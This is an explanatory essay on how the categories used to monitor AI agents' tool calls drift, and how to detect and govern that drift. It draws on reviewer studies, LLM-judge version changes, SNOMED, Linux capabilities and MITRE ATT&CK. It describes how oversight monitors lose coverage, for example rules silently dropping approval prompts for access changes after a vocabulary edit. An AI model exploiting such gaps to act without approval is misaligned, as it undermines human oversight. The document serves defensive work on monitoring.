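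Reviewers who oversee agents often get lopsided feedback. A reviewer who blocks a harmless call soon hears from an annoyed colleague, but one who approves a harmful deletion may hear nothing for months. This probably pushes reviewers to narrow the category of harmful actions. The testers in Anthropic's experiment fit this pattern because they refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, although fatigue could explain that equally well. Someone who reads the logs afterwards and gets no reaction is closer to Levari's participants, and may widen the category instead. Reviewers and log readers could therefore drift in opposite directions while using the same definition.

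Models don't necessarily behave like people. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a very small neural network on a similar task and found that it favoured the common category and recognised only 61% of the rare cases. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), the language model LLaMA-3 found harmful sentences less reliably when they made up a smaller part of the text. Neither result is strong evidence about a classifier that judges one call at a time, because its input doesn't include a run of harmless cases that could shift its judgement.

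### Criteria that change during grading

People can also change a category because of what they learn from the cases. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's work. In the standard task, the model had to pick out up to three well-known people or organisations from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners marked its answers good or bad, and a program used these grades to select automatic tests that matched their standards.

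Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two began with the rule that everything the model picked out must be a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of it was. Several participants went back to change earlier grades, but one twice marked an answer bad only to be consistent with previous grades.

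Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They argue that people need criteria to grade but discover their criteria by grading, so nobody can settle them completely in advance. The participants had at most 40 minutes, so the study can't show whether their criteria would have settled with more practice. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they would have, and point out that courts also keep refining their standards as new cases arrive.

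Many such changes are improvements. A reviewer who sees `sync_folders` empty a folder for the first time has learned something about destructive actions that the definition's author may have missed. The harm comes from mixing labels made under the old and new readings. The company should have labellers look through a varied batch of real calls before it settles on a definition, and one of Shankar's participants recommended at least 20 examples. After that, a labeller who wants to read a category differently should note the case and the date, and keep to the old reading until somebody decides whether to change it. If the company adopts the new reading, it can handle older cases as the moderators in *Case as Judge* do, by searching for the main subjects of the changed rule and correcting the labels and reasons of the cases it affects.

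### When the labelling model changes

The many people who tagged pages on Delicious changed their habits one at a time, but when a company uses a model to label calls, one update to the model can change how it labels every later call.

The company may not know that an update has happened. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways a provider can change a model that customers reach under a fixed name. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. In both cases, the model's responses don't reveal the change, so an earlier test can stop being valid without anybody noticing.

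Such changes can affect some categories more than others. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how often five models refused to discuss various topics and found that refusal rates changed over time in four of them. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less than GPT-4.1, but it had not announced the fluctuations within individual categories. OpenAI's separate moderation service stayed constant between public updates, so a dedicated classifier may label more consistently over time than a general chatbot.

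The closest evidence on category labels comes from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), in which different models labelled the same posts. Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 mostly agreed, but Gemini labelled many of Gemma's "intolerance" and "threat" posts as only "rude", and a few as safe. A company that switched from Gemma to Gemini would therefore get fewer reports under the rule "report every threat", even if people posted the same things. Gemma and Gemini are separate lines of models, so this is a bigger change than a routine update.

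Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied updates within the same line. They had the old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same instructions. They then checked how much of the top 30% changed:

| Update | Average score | Change in the top 30% | Part beyond ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient | 37% | 12 points |
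| Gemma 3 to 4 | Possibly stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient, but nearly all scores identical | 59% | 14 points |

The last column matters because a model's choices also vary when the same version scores the proposals twice. Much of the change for Qwen and Mistral would have happened without an update.

Newer versions weren't consistently stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found the same for essay grading. All five version changes it tested shifted grading severity, but the size and direction of the shift varied, even within one model family.

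Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of failure. If the new version is simply stricter or more lenient throughout, the company can adjust the threshold. If it ranks cases in a different order, changing the threshold won't restore the old one, so the company has to relabel the cases or keep the old version. If it gives nearly every case the same score, the company shouldn't use it. Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score but wrote a specific justification for each, so somebody who read only its comments would have thought it was working. It didn't have this problem when it scored code reviews, so the company should test a new version on its own tool calls.

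### Why a changed share is ambiguous

The simplest sign of drift is a change in a category's share of all calls. But the share depends on the agents as well as the labeller. Suppose the agents make 10,000 calls a month. In January, 500 of them are destructive by the company's definition. The labeller recognises 90% of these and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless calls. The table compares January with three possible Junes, judged by the same definition:

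| Month | Destructive calls | Correctly labelled | Harmless calls labelled destructive | Total in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 500 | 450 | 95 | 545 |
| June, agents destroy more | 900 | 810 | 91 | 901 |
| June, labeller reads the category more broadly | 500 | 450 | 451 | 901 |
| June, agents destroy less and labeller reads more broadly | 200 | 180 | 365 | 545 |

A manager can't tell from 901 whether to restrict the agents or retrain the reviewers, and may conclude from 545 that nothing has changed, although the agents have improved a great deal.

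Shares are still worth watching because they are very easy to calculate and show where to look. The company should compare them for each category and each tool, since an overall measure can miss a change in one category. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a test on online comments, the overall measure of change stayed below its alarm threshold while the rate of attacks on people's identity rose by about three percentage points.

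### Relabelling a fixed set of cases

To separate the two causes, the company can keep a set of past calls and have its current labeller relabel them at intervals. People first agree on the correct labels. The company stores these with everything the labeller needs to know about each call, such as whether the recycle bin was on, but hides the labels from the labeller. Since the stored calls never change, a consistent change in their labels must come from the labeller. If the agents simply destroyed more in June, the set would get the same labels as in January. If the labeller had begun to read the category more broadly, it would label more of the harmless calls in the set as destructive.

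*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this method on models that grade other models' answers. In each of 60 simulated runs, the grading model changed partway through from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 fixed cases, one of which was regraded for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 on another. With 50 cases, one regraded for every 20 new items, it detected only 7% of the changes. In another test with the smaller set, it misattributed the grader's change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, an error that can lead a company to fix the wrong thing.

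Frequent checks need a stricter threshold. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 independent checks is 64%. In Li's data, a common method that repeats such a test after every observation raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li's method accumulates evidence so that the overall risk stays below 10% however often somebody checks. A company that checks once a month could instead allow a risk of 0.4% per check, or about 5% over a year.

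The set should include plenty of borderline calls, because their labels are the most likely to change. If an update changes 1% of labels, a set of 200 cases has about a 13% chance of showing no change. Before an update, the company should also run the old model on the set twice to see how much its labels vary without an update. If the old version is still available afterward, the company can have both versions label a sample of current calls to see how much of any change in the category shares is due to the update.

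The company should mix the old cases into human reviewers' ordinary work, with names changed so that nobody recognises them. Levari's results are another reason to spread them out. If reviewers got the whole set at once, with half of the calls destructive, they might temporarily return to their January standard, which would hide the drift the company wants to measure.

A labeller that passes the test may still be poor. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested as safety judges kept their verdicts on most cases when given new context. Such a model would look stable, but it might ignore a correction to the definition. The company can check for this by adding pairs of calls that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether a backup exists.

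The set also becomes outdated because it contains no calls from tools the company adopted later. Somebody should add new cases regularly and report results for the original ones separately. The set can't show that a tool has changed either, for example by starting to bypass the recycle bin, because the stored calls keep their correct January labels.

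## Who may change the vocabulary, and by what rules

Categories can drift unintentionally, but a company sometimes has to change them on purpose. For example, reviewers may learn that `sync_folders` can empty a folder, or the company may connect the agent to door locks that no category covers. Unless the editors are careful, changing the categories also changes what existing rules and old log entries mean. Hospitals have had this problem for much longer, and their doctors may need to interpret a diagnosis decades after it was recorded.

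### Cimino's requirements for medical vocabularies

The standard reference on the subject is Cimino's *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998), which lists twelve requirements. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026) still describes them as foundational. Six of them matter most for stability: one meaning per concept (Cimino's word for a category), permanent meanings, identifiers that carry no meaning, several levels of detail, no catch-alls, and graceful change.

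"Diabetes" is too vague to be a concept because it doesn't distinguish diabetes mellitus from diabetes insipidus, a different disease. "MI" is ambiguous because it could stand for myocardial infarction, mitral insufficiency or medical informatics. A broad concept can still have a single meaning. "Myocardial infarction" covers infarctions on either side of the heart, just as "destructive" can cover both deleting and overwriting. Cimino also separates a concept from the context in which somebody records it, as in "family history of myocardial infarction". The company's log should likewise have one category for deletions and a separate field for whether the agent only proposed the deletion, a person blocked it or it went ahead.

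Once a concept exists, its meaning must never change, although editors may rename it or mark it as out of date. When a vocabulary adds "percutaneous pacemaker", its editors can rename the old concept "pacemaker" to "implantable pacemaker", because it had always meant that. But they can't rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" to "hepatitis C". A patient given the older diagnosis in 1980 didn't necessarily have hepatitis C, so the new name would add a claim to the record that no doctor had made. The editors can't delete the old concept either, because old records still use it.

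Suppose a company's category `ACT-06` has the label "send message", but its definition covers only e-mail. When the agent gets access to a chat program, the company can rename `ACT-06` to "send e-mail" and add a category for chat messages. The old log entries remain correct because the definition of `ACT-06` hasn't changed. The company still needs to check its rules, because someone who wrote "ask before sending a message" may have wanted the rule to cover anything the agent sends.

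Suppose `ACT-09`, "unexplained file removal", covers calls after which files went missing for no known reason. The IT manager later finds that `sync_folders` caused most of these removals and wants to rename the category "removal by synchronisation". As in the hepatitis case, some of the files may have disappeared in another way, such as through a Windows junction, and the new name would attribute their removal to synchronisation without anyone having checked. The company should stop using `ACT-09` for new calls, keep it readable in the log, and create a new category for synchronisation.

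Identifiers should carry no meaning, because meaning makes later changes harder. Suppose a vocabulary gives a broad concept the code 1000, a narrower one 1200 and a still narrower one 1280. People can read the hierarchy from the codes, but each level has room for only ten concepts, and nobody can move a concept without changing its code. A concept that belongs in two places would need two codes. Using a name as an identifier causes a similar problem, because editors can't improve the name without changing the identifier.

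Different users also need different levels of detail. A general practitioner may want to record only "diabetes mellitus", while a specialist needs "insulin-dependent type II diabetes mellitus". The vocabulary should offer both terms and record that the second is a kind of the first, just as "delete" is a kind of "destructive action".

The philosopher Barry Smith objects to building vocabularies from concepts. *New Desiderata for Biomedical Terminologies* points out that Cimino treats concepts as meanings but also links them by relations such as "caused by", which hold between things in the world. Smith wants medical terms to refer directly to kinds of thing that exist independently of us. This would exclude an entry such as "gallbladder calculus without mention of cholecystitis", which partly describes what somebody wrote down. *In defense of the Desiderata* replies that vocabularies need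 both concepts and kinds that exist independently of us, while *Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology* argues that realism doesn't provide a method for building them. "Destructive action" is hardly a kind that exists independently of us, since the company chose its boundary. But Smith's example is a good reason to avoid a category such as "deletion with no backup mentioned", which mixes a fact about the call with a gap in the log.

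### Why "other" keeps changing its meaning

Suppose the company starts with four categories: delete, send, pay and other. In January the agent makes 50 calls that count as "other": 30 change calendars, 15 change access permissions and 5 operate door locks. A rule requires the agent to ask before any "other" action. In March the company adds a category for permission changes, with these results:

1. "Other" used to mean "not delete, send or pay". It now means "not delete, send, pay or change permissions", although nobody has edited it.
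2. New calls that change permissions go into the new category.
3. The rule about "other" no longer covers them. If nobody writes a rule for the new category, the agent may be able to change permissions without asking.
4. The number of "other" calls falls from 50 a month to 35, even if the agent behaves exactly as before.
5. The January entries keep the label "other" in its old sense, so the company can't compare them with the March entries without relabelling them.

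The meaning can also widen. If the company retired the category "pay", payments would become "other" actions.

Cimino therefore rejects "not elsewhere classified", the medical equivalent of "other". SNOMED CT, the vocabulary the two coders struggled with earlier, excludes such codes for the same reason. SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies* explains that each new specific code narrows what a "not elsewhere classified" code covers.

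A similar phrase, "not otherwise specified", is much less of a problem because it means only that the record gives no further detail. "Pneumonia, not otherwise specified" means pneumonia, and that doesn't change when the vocabulary adds new kinds of pneumonia. The company can let a labeller choose "destructive" without saying which kind, but it shouldn't have a category called "other destructive action".

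Labellers still need an option for calls that fit no category. The company can give them a status, "unclassified", which means that nobody has yet decided on a category. The status goes in its own field and sends the call to a person, who decides whether the call may run and, later, which category it belongs in. Adding a category will shorten the queue of unclassified calls without changing what the status means. The company can also use the queue to find missing categories. For example, 15 permission changes waiting there would be a good reason to add a category for them.

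The difference disappears if nobody reviews the queue. Each unclassified call should therefore have a named reviewer and a deadline, and no rule should let unclassified calls run just because there are many of them.

### A Linux permission that kept growing

A category can become a catch-all without anyone intending it. Linux traditionally gave its administrator account, root, the power to do anything. Since version 2.2, it has divided this power into separate permissions called capabilities, so a program can receive only the powers it needs. `CAP_SYS_TIME`, for example, lets a program set the clock. When developers add a feature that needs protection, they must choose a capability for it.

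Many of them have chosen `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, counted the places where Linux 3.2 checked for any capability and found that 451 of the 1,167 checks (39%) were for this one. Leaving out device drivers and code for less common processors, its share grew from 16% in Linux 2.2 to 30% in Linux 3.2. Kerrisk updated the count in August 2019 in a comment on the article (LWN's comment feed, *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*), which put the share in the whole of Linux 5.2 at just over 45%.

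The capability now covers many unrelated powers, such as attaching disks, changing the computer's name and typing into somebody else's terminal. A program that needs one gets them all, and can use some of them to gain the rest of root's powers.

Kerrisk attributes the growth to the way people develop Linux. No central authority assigned capabilities, and developers had little guidance on which to choose. They were also reluctant to create new ones, because a long list is hard to administer. The name contributed too, since almost any protected feature is something a system administrator might use. A category called "administrative action" will probably grow the same way at a company that lets each team label its own tools.

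Developers have since split some powers off from `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. According to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, Linux 2.6.37 introduced a capability for the system log. Version 5.8 added one for monitoring performance and another for BPF, which runs small programs inside the core of the system. Version 5.9 added one for saving a running program and resuming it later. For the last three, Linux still accepts `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` as well, so that old programs keep working. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` is therefore no weaker, and the split improves security only when administrators switch programs to the narrower capabilities.

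Some readers of Kerrisk's article defended the catch-all. One argued that if forty capabilities each let a program take over the whole computer, having forty is no safer than having one. Another preferred adding new powers to `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, because everyone already knew it was dangerous. If a developer added a new power to a harmless-looking capability instead, every program with that capability would gain the power without its owner noticing.

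This is a fair argument against forcing a new action into an existing category. If the company filed door-lock calls under "calendar changes" because both involve schedules, a rule allowing calendar changes would also let the agent unlock the office. A catch-all category with a strict rule would be safer, but the "unclassified" status is just as strict and doesn't leave door locks in the same category as everything else.

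Linux man-pages now tells developers to avoid `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` if they can, and to look for a capability that already covers similar uses. If they need a new capability, it should be broad enough to cover related features later. The manual describes `CAP_SYS_PACCT`, which controls a single function, as probably a mistake. The company should similarly avoid creating a category for every new tool.

### Six kinds of edit

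An edit is safe for a rule if every call gets the same response afterwards as it did before. By this test, few kinds of edit are always safe:

| Edit | Example | Safe for existing rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Add | "Door-lock action", for calls that were unclassified | Yes, if no calls leave an existing category, but the new one needs its own rule |
| Rename | "Destructive action" becomes "destructive call" | Yes, if rules use the identifier and the definition stays the same |
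| Split | "Destructive" becomes "delete" and "overwrite" | Only if the old identifier still covers both |
| Merge | "Delete file" and "delete folder" become "delete" | Only if the rules treated both alike |
| Move | "Reset password" moves from "account actions" to "security actions" | Yes for rules about resetting passwords, but not for rules about the two broader categories |
| Retire | "Send fax" | Only if such calls no longer occur or the rules switch to an exact equivalent |

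The table omits changes to definitions because, under Cimino's requirement of permanence, changing a definition means retiring one category and adding another. When the company changed "removes or overwrites stored data" to "permanently removes stored data", it should have retired `ACT-04` and created a new identifier. A program can report that a rule refers to a retired identifier, but it can't easily detect that the meaning of an existing one has changed.

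Cimino lists good and bad reasons for change. The good ones include adding or refining concepts, resolving ambiguity, removing duplicates and making minor name changes. The bad ones are creating duplicates, changing a name so much that the meaning changes, changing a concept's code and reusing an old code. Reusing codes could be especially harmful in oversight. If the company retired "send fax" and gave its code to "send payment", an old rule that allowed faxes would allow payments.

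A well-justified edit to the vocabulary can still be unsafe for the rules that use it. Splitting an ambiguous category may greatly improve the vocabulary, but somebody still has to decide which of the new categories each rule written for the old one should cover.

### How medical vocabularies record their edits

SNOMED International's *Fully Specified Name* sets out rules for renaming concepts in SNOMED CT. Editors can make a minor change to a concept's full name, such as correcting a spelling or changing "appendectomy" to "excision of appendix", without changing the concept's identifier. They retire the old name and give the new one its own identifier, which preserves the history of names. If a new name would change the concept's meaning, they must retire the concept.

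Retired concepts stay in the vocabulary as inactive entries. Editors record why they retired each one and, where possible, link it to a replacement. The table combines the links in SNOMED International's *Changes to Components* with Lee and colleagues' counts for December 2025:

| Reason for retirement | Link to the replacement | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | "Same as" one concept | 38,888 |
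| Ambiguous | "Possibly equivalent to" one or more | 32,800 |
| Outdated | "Replaced by" one, "possibly replaced by" several, or no link | 9,041 |
| Taken from a classification, such as "not elsewhere classified" | Usually "replaced by" the broader concept, or "partially equivalent to" several | 9,011 |
| Contains an error that affects the meaning | "Replaced by" one | 2,545 |
| Meaning unknown | No link | 415 |

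Another 51,109 concepts have other recorded reasons, such as a move elsewhere or a conflict with editorial policy. Duplicates and ambiguous concepts make up about half of all retirements with a recorded reason, and outdated concepts only about 6%. So editors seem to have retired far more concepts because of flaws in the vocabulary than because medicine had changed. The company should expect to correct its own early categories even if its tools don't change.

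SNOMED International's *Attribute Value Reference Set* notes that the reason for retiring a concept may determine how to treat existing records, protocols and queries. For oversight rules, only "same as" links are safe to follow automatically. A "possibly equivalent to" link requires a person to choose. Even a "replaced by" link can be dangerous, because the replacement may be broader. Suppose a rule lets "other file actions" run without a prompt, and the company replaces that category with its parent, "file actions". A program that followed the link would let the agent delete files without asking.

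Good records make it possible to replace retired concepts, but doing so still takes work. *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* describes a check of 868 expressions that a project had built from the January 2021 edition of SNOMED CT. By 2024, 161 of them (19%) contained a retired concept. The researchers found an active equivalent for all 79 retired concepts, and an expert checked each equivalent by hand.

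The editors of RxNorm, a US vocabulary of drug names, retire codes entered by mistake. When two codes turn out to refer to the same thing, they either keep one and retire the other, or replace both with a new code. However, *Building a drug ontology based on RxNorm and other sources* reports that RxNorm had no comprehensive list of retired codes before April 2009, and that 40 codes had later disappeared without a recorded reason. Users of those codes couldn't tell whether to look for a replacement or discard the data. The company can avoid this problem by keeping a list that gives the date, kind of edit, reason, replacement and editor for every change.

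### Who proposes, who decides and on what evidence

Somebody also has to decide which edits to make. The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods for attacking computer systems, and has for years had an established procedure for changing it. The Model Context Protocol's procedure for new hints is much newer, and the questions it uses are still tentative.

| | ATT&CK | Model Context Protocol hints |
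|---|---|---|
| Who may propose | Anyone | Anyone |
| Main evidence | Use in real attacks | A concrete change in what clients do |
| Who decides | MITRE | The protocol's maintainers |
| Who advises | A council of 12 | An interest group |
| When changes appear | About every six months | In a new version of the specification |

MITRE's *Contribute* sets a strict test for adding a technique, ATT&CK's term for a category of attack. Real attackers must have used the technique, so a demonstration in a laboratory or a security exercise isn't enough. The proposal must include public references, name the closest existing techniques and explain how the new one differs. MITRE uses many proposals to improve existing entries instead of adding new ones. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* is slightly less strict about sources, since MITRE also draws on research into new techniques that closely resemble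 what attackers commonly do.

The protocol's test has more to do with how people would use a hint. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol put forward five questions:

1. What would a client do differently because of the hint?
2. Does the client have to trust the hint for it to be useful?
3. Could the proposer use `_meta` instead, a field in which anyone can add their own information about a tool?
4. Does the hint help a client judge combinations of tools?
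5. Is it really a hint, or does its value depend on a guarantee that it's true?

Suppose someone proposes a hint for tools that start another agent. The hint would be useful because a client could ask the user before running such a tool. The client would have to trust the tool's author, since a dishonest one could leave the hint out or set it to "no". A company that runs both the server and the client could start with a private field in `_meta`, but other companies' clients wouldn't recognise it. The hint would also help clients spot risky combinations of tools, since the new agent might be able to send out data that the first agent had read. But if the company must be certain that no second agent ever gets a password, it needs access controls, because a hint can't enforce anything.

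MITRE's test keeps speculative entries out of ATT&CK, but an oversight vocabulary sometimes needs a category before any incident has happened. For example, the company should have a category for unlocking doors before the agent unlocks one for a burglar. The question about client behaviour is a better main test, because it allows a category for a danger nobody has seen yet if some rule would treat it differently. MITRE's requirement to compare a proposal with existing entries is still worth copying. The company could ask for the rule that would use the new category, the closest existing category, and a few real or invented calls to test whether labellers agree.

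MITRE's decisions affect many organisations, and in February 2026 it formed an advisory council. MITRE (2026) lists 12 members, including people from Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase, a hospital company, Purdue University and the US cybersecurity agency. They advise on strategy, content, methods and quality standards but have no governing authority, so users have an early chance to object to a harmful change but cannot stop it. MITRE describes the council as independent, although two of its members are MITRE's own chief technology officer and the head of ATT&CK.

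The protocol's interest group includes people from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic. These companies build both clients and servers, so they know what authors can label and what clients can do with the labels. The people who write oversight rules have different concerns, so the company should consult its own rule writers before each edit that could affect them.

A large change needs more notice than a small one. In 2020 MITRE reorganised the main part of ATT&CK, which covers attacks on businesses. MITRE's *Updates July 2020* (2020) reports that 266 techniques became 156 techniques and 272 narrower sub-techniques. MITRE had released most of the new version as a beta in March, giving users about four months to try it. Tripwire (2020), a security company, explained that each old technique had stayed a technique, become a sub-technique, merged with others or been retired. It expected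 the transition to be painful for most organisations, but worthwhile.

Different people can be responsible for different parts of a vocabulary. MITRE's draft *Versioning Philosophy* describes separate version numbers for the general file format, which an outside standards organisation controls, for ATT&CK's own data structure, and for the content of each entry, which ATT&CK's curators manage. The company could similarly let its IT manager change the log's format but leave definitions to the person who maintains the vocabulary. It should also record changes to the editing rules, as SNOMED International does in its *Editorial Guide Change Log*. In September 2026, for example, SNOMED CT's editors substantially revised their criteria for adding organisms.

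### Central control and local additions

Central control keeps a category's meaning the same for everyone, but it can be slow. SNOMED International's *Requirements for external editors of SNOMED CT International release* acknowledges that the vocabulary's size can delay the changes users ask for, and sets out how qualified outsiders can edit it directly. Requests also take effort. Te Whatu Ora's *Guidelines for requesting changes to SNOMED CT content* (2022), from New Zealand's health service, asks for a proposed use and an authoritative public source for each new concept. Those requirements are reasonable for a disease, but a company that connects its agent to the door locks needs a new category within a day.

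SNOMED International lets its members add concepts in their own extensions, so countries can avoid some of the delay. People in New Zealand can request a concept for either the international edition or the national one. The protocol's `_meta` field allows something similar, and the protocol's maintainers recommend trying an idea there before proposing it as a hint. The proposal would then have evidence from actual use as well as a design.

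Neither central control nor local freedom is enough by itself. Local additions may multiply and overlap, as free tags do. Linux had a shared list, but nobody was in charge of how developers used it, and one category came to cover much of what the others were meant to cover.

A sensible division is to let a central body control the shared categories and let each company add its own without redefining the shared ones. Local identifiers should carry a prefix that shows who created them. The prefix departs from Cimino's advice to use meaningless identifiers, but it records only the category's origin, which won't change.

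Where possible, a local category should be a narrower version of a shared one. If the company adds "delete client folder" under the shared category "delete", shared rules about deletion still apply, and the company can add a stricter rule for client folders. If the company has to create "unlock door" outside every shared category, no shared rule will cover it, so the company should write its own rule before giving the agent access to the locks. When the central body later adopts a category for door locks, the company should compare the definitions before linking the two categories as "same as". If the shared category also covers locking, a rule that stops the agent from unlocking the door at night would also stop it from locking the door.

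## What happens to a rule when its categories change

A central body's edits to a taxonomy also affect companies that had no say in them. On 28 April 2026, MITRE released version 19 of ATT&CK, its catalogue of attack methods, and split a long-standing category in two. Many organisations had rules that depended on it. In a 2022 survey cited by MITRE, more than 80% of the North American organisations surveyed called ATT&CK critical or very important to their security strategy.

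### One identifier with two meanings

ATT&CK groups its techniques under tactics, which are goals an attacker might have, such as stealing passwords. Before version 19, the identifier TA0005 stood for Defense Evasion, or avoiding detection. MITRE's old definition covered both disguising malware and switching off security software. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists the split of this tactic among the biggest changes in version 19. MITRE now defines the halves separately:

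| Tactic | Identifier | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (old) | TA0005 | Avoid detection, whether by hiding or by disabling defences |
| Stealth (new) | TA0005 | Hide, and pass as normal behaviour |
| Defense Impairment (new) | TA0112 | Break security tools so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening |

MITRE had good reasons for the split, which Cat Self of its ATT&CK team explained in a talk in October 2025. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*, a security vendor's notes on the talk, reports that the old tactic had over 45 techniques and had become a "dumping ground", much like `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in Linux. It also didn't fit MITRE's definition of a tactic, because attackers try to avoid detection throughout an attack as a means to some other goal.

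The new division also helps defenders choose a response. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) explains that when an attacker is hiding, the security tools still work and analysts have to search ordinary activity for signs of the attack. When an attacker has disabled a tool, the company should contain the damage at once and check which tools it can still trust.

Users had about six months' notice. Self apologised for the disruption and presented a draft for comment. MITRE published its rationale in March and released a crosswalk alongside the new version.

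The problem is the identifier. Cimino's requirement that a concept's meaning never change would have given both halves new identifiers, but Stealth kept TA0005. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* describes what this means for users of Elastic's security software, which raises an alert when a detection rule matches suspicious activity. Each alert stores its own copy of the tactic's identifier and name. When a user remaps a rule to version 19, the new mapping applies only to later alerts. These invented alerts show what a search for TA0005 would then find:

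| Alert | Stored identifier | Stored name | Found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised malware, March | TA0005 | Defense Evasion | Yes |
| Antivirus switched off, March | TA0005 | Defense Evasion | Yes |
| Disguised malware, June, rule remapped | TA0005 | Stealth | Yes |
| Antivirus switched off, June, rule remapped | TA0112 | Defense Impairment | No |
| Antivirus switched off, June, rule not yet remapped | TA0005 | Defense Evasion | Yes |

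The number of TA0005 alerts could therefore fall in May even if attackers did the same things as in April. Anyone charting those alerts to watch for disabled antivirus programs would stop seeing new cases as their colleagues remapped the rules.

A user who wants only the new meaning of TA0005 can search for that ID together with the stored name "Stealth". Filtering by release date wouldn't work, because each rule changes on the day somebody remaps it. To see both old Defense Evasion alerts and new Defense Impairment alerts, Elastic suggests searching for either TA0005 or TA0112. That search finds all the cases of disabled antivirus, but it also finds all the disguised malware.

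### Which rules a program could remap

Elastic updated the rules it supplies, but users had to remap the rules they had written themselves. MITRE had merged the technique T1562 and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, T1685, and had given the other sub-techniques new identifiers. For part of the remapping, users could simply look up each old identifier and replace it.

For each remaining Defense Evasion rule, the user had to judge whether the behaviour it detected was a way of hiding or a way of disabling a defence. Some techniques now belong to both tactics, and a few moved to other tactics. Elastic's software flags the rules that need attention, but it can't determine what each rule was meant to detect.

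A rule that still refers to T1562 is visibly out of date. T1211, however, kept its identifier when its name changed from "Exploitation for Defense Evasion" to "Exploitation for Stealth", and attacks that exploit a flaw to break a defence moved to a new technique, T1687. A rule that refers to T1211 by identifier alone still looks current, even if its author wrote it to catch the attacks that moved.

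### Fifteen prompts that disappear

The same kind of edit can remove an agent's approval prompts. In an invented example, a company has a log of 1,000 agent actions, of which 40 are "destructive" (`ACT-04`). Under the company's rule, the agent must ask before any `ACT-04` action, and the other 960 run without a prompt. Of the 40, 15 removed a colleague's access to a folder, and only the IT department could restore it.

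Version 2 of the vocabulary moves those 15 actions to a new category, "access change" (`ACT-12`), and leaves the other 25 in `ACT-04`. Nobody changes the rule, so it now covers 25 of the logged actions instead of 40. The next time the agent removes the bookkeeper's access to the client files, it doesn't ask first.

The company can catch this before it adopts version 2 by replaying the log. It applies the rules to each logged action under both versions and counts the actions that get a different response:

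share of changed outcomes = actions with a different response / all logged actions

Here the share is 15/1,000, or 1.5%. The measure counts changed responses because changing an action's category doesn't harm a rule if the response stays the same. If the company adds a rule to ask before any access change, the 15 actions still have a new category, but the share falls to zero.

The release test should have separate limits for lost and added prompts. A single limit of 2% would have allowed this version, although it removes 15 of the 40 prompts (37.5%). The company could accept a small share of added prompts, since they only take up people's attention. It should accept no lost prompts except those that a named person has agreed to give up. One decision can cover all 15 access changes, so getting this agreement needn't take long.

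Even if none of 1,000 randomly chosen actions changes its outcome, the true share of changed outcomes could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which is 30 actions a month for a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a month. The log can't include actions that no agent has taken, so the company should also test some rare and invented cases, such as a call that removes the last administrator's access.

If a model does the labelling, replaying the log twice under the old version shows how many outcomes differ by chance.

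### Pinned rules and rules that follow the latest version

The company could also have avoided the problem by pinning its rule. A pinned rule specifies which version of the taxonomy defines its categories, as in "ask before any `ACT-04` action, as defined in version 1". A rule that doesn't specify a version usually follows the definitions in the latest one.

US agencies face the same choice when they write regulations. They often set technical requirements by referring to somebody else's publication, such as an industry standard, which then becomes part of the regulation. This is called incorporation by reference, and part 51 of title 1 of the federal regulations governs it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits each reference to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register approved: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." FindLaw's *Code of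 Federal Regulations Title 1. General Provisions § 1.51.1 Policy* shows the same wording in January 2025. According to the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the regulations, the agency must state the publication's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number.

This keeps the decision with the agency. If regulations followed the latest edition, a private publisher could change what the law requires by revising its document. A company whose rules always use the latest version of an outside vocabulary gives the vocabulary's maintainers a similar power over the company's agents.

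International standards allow both kinds of reference, which ISO calls dated and undated. Under the usual clause, which Electric Book Works' *Normative references* reproduces, a dated reference means only the edition cited, and an undated one means the latest edition with any amendments. oneM2M's *Normative references* makes the same distinction but calls the references "specific" and "non-specific". This practice lets readers tell which kind they are looking at, whereas they have to guess when an oversight rule just uses the word "destructive".

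A pinned rule can become outdated. Suppose version 2 also clarifies that `sync_folders` calls which delete files are destructive, after labellers using version 1 had treated them as copying. A rule pinned to version 1 would keep its 15 prompts about access but still miss the deletions. A rule that follows the latest version would catch the deletions but lose the prompts about access, without anyone at the company having decided on either change.

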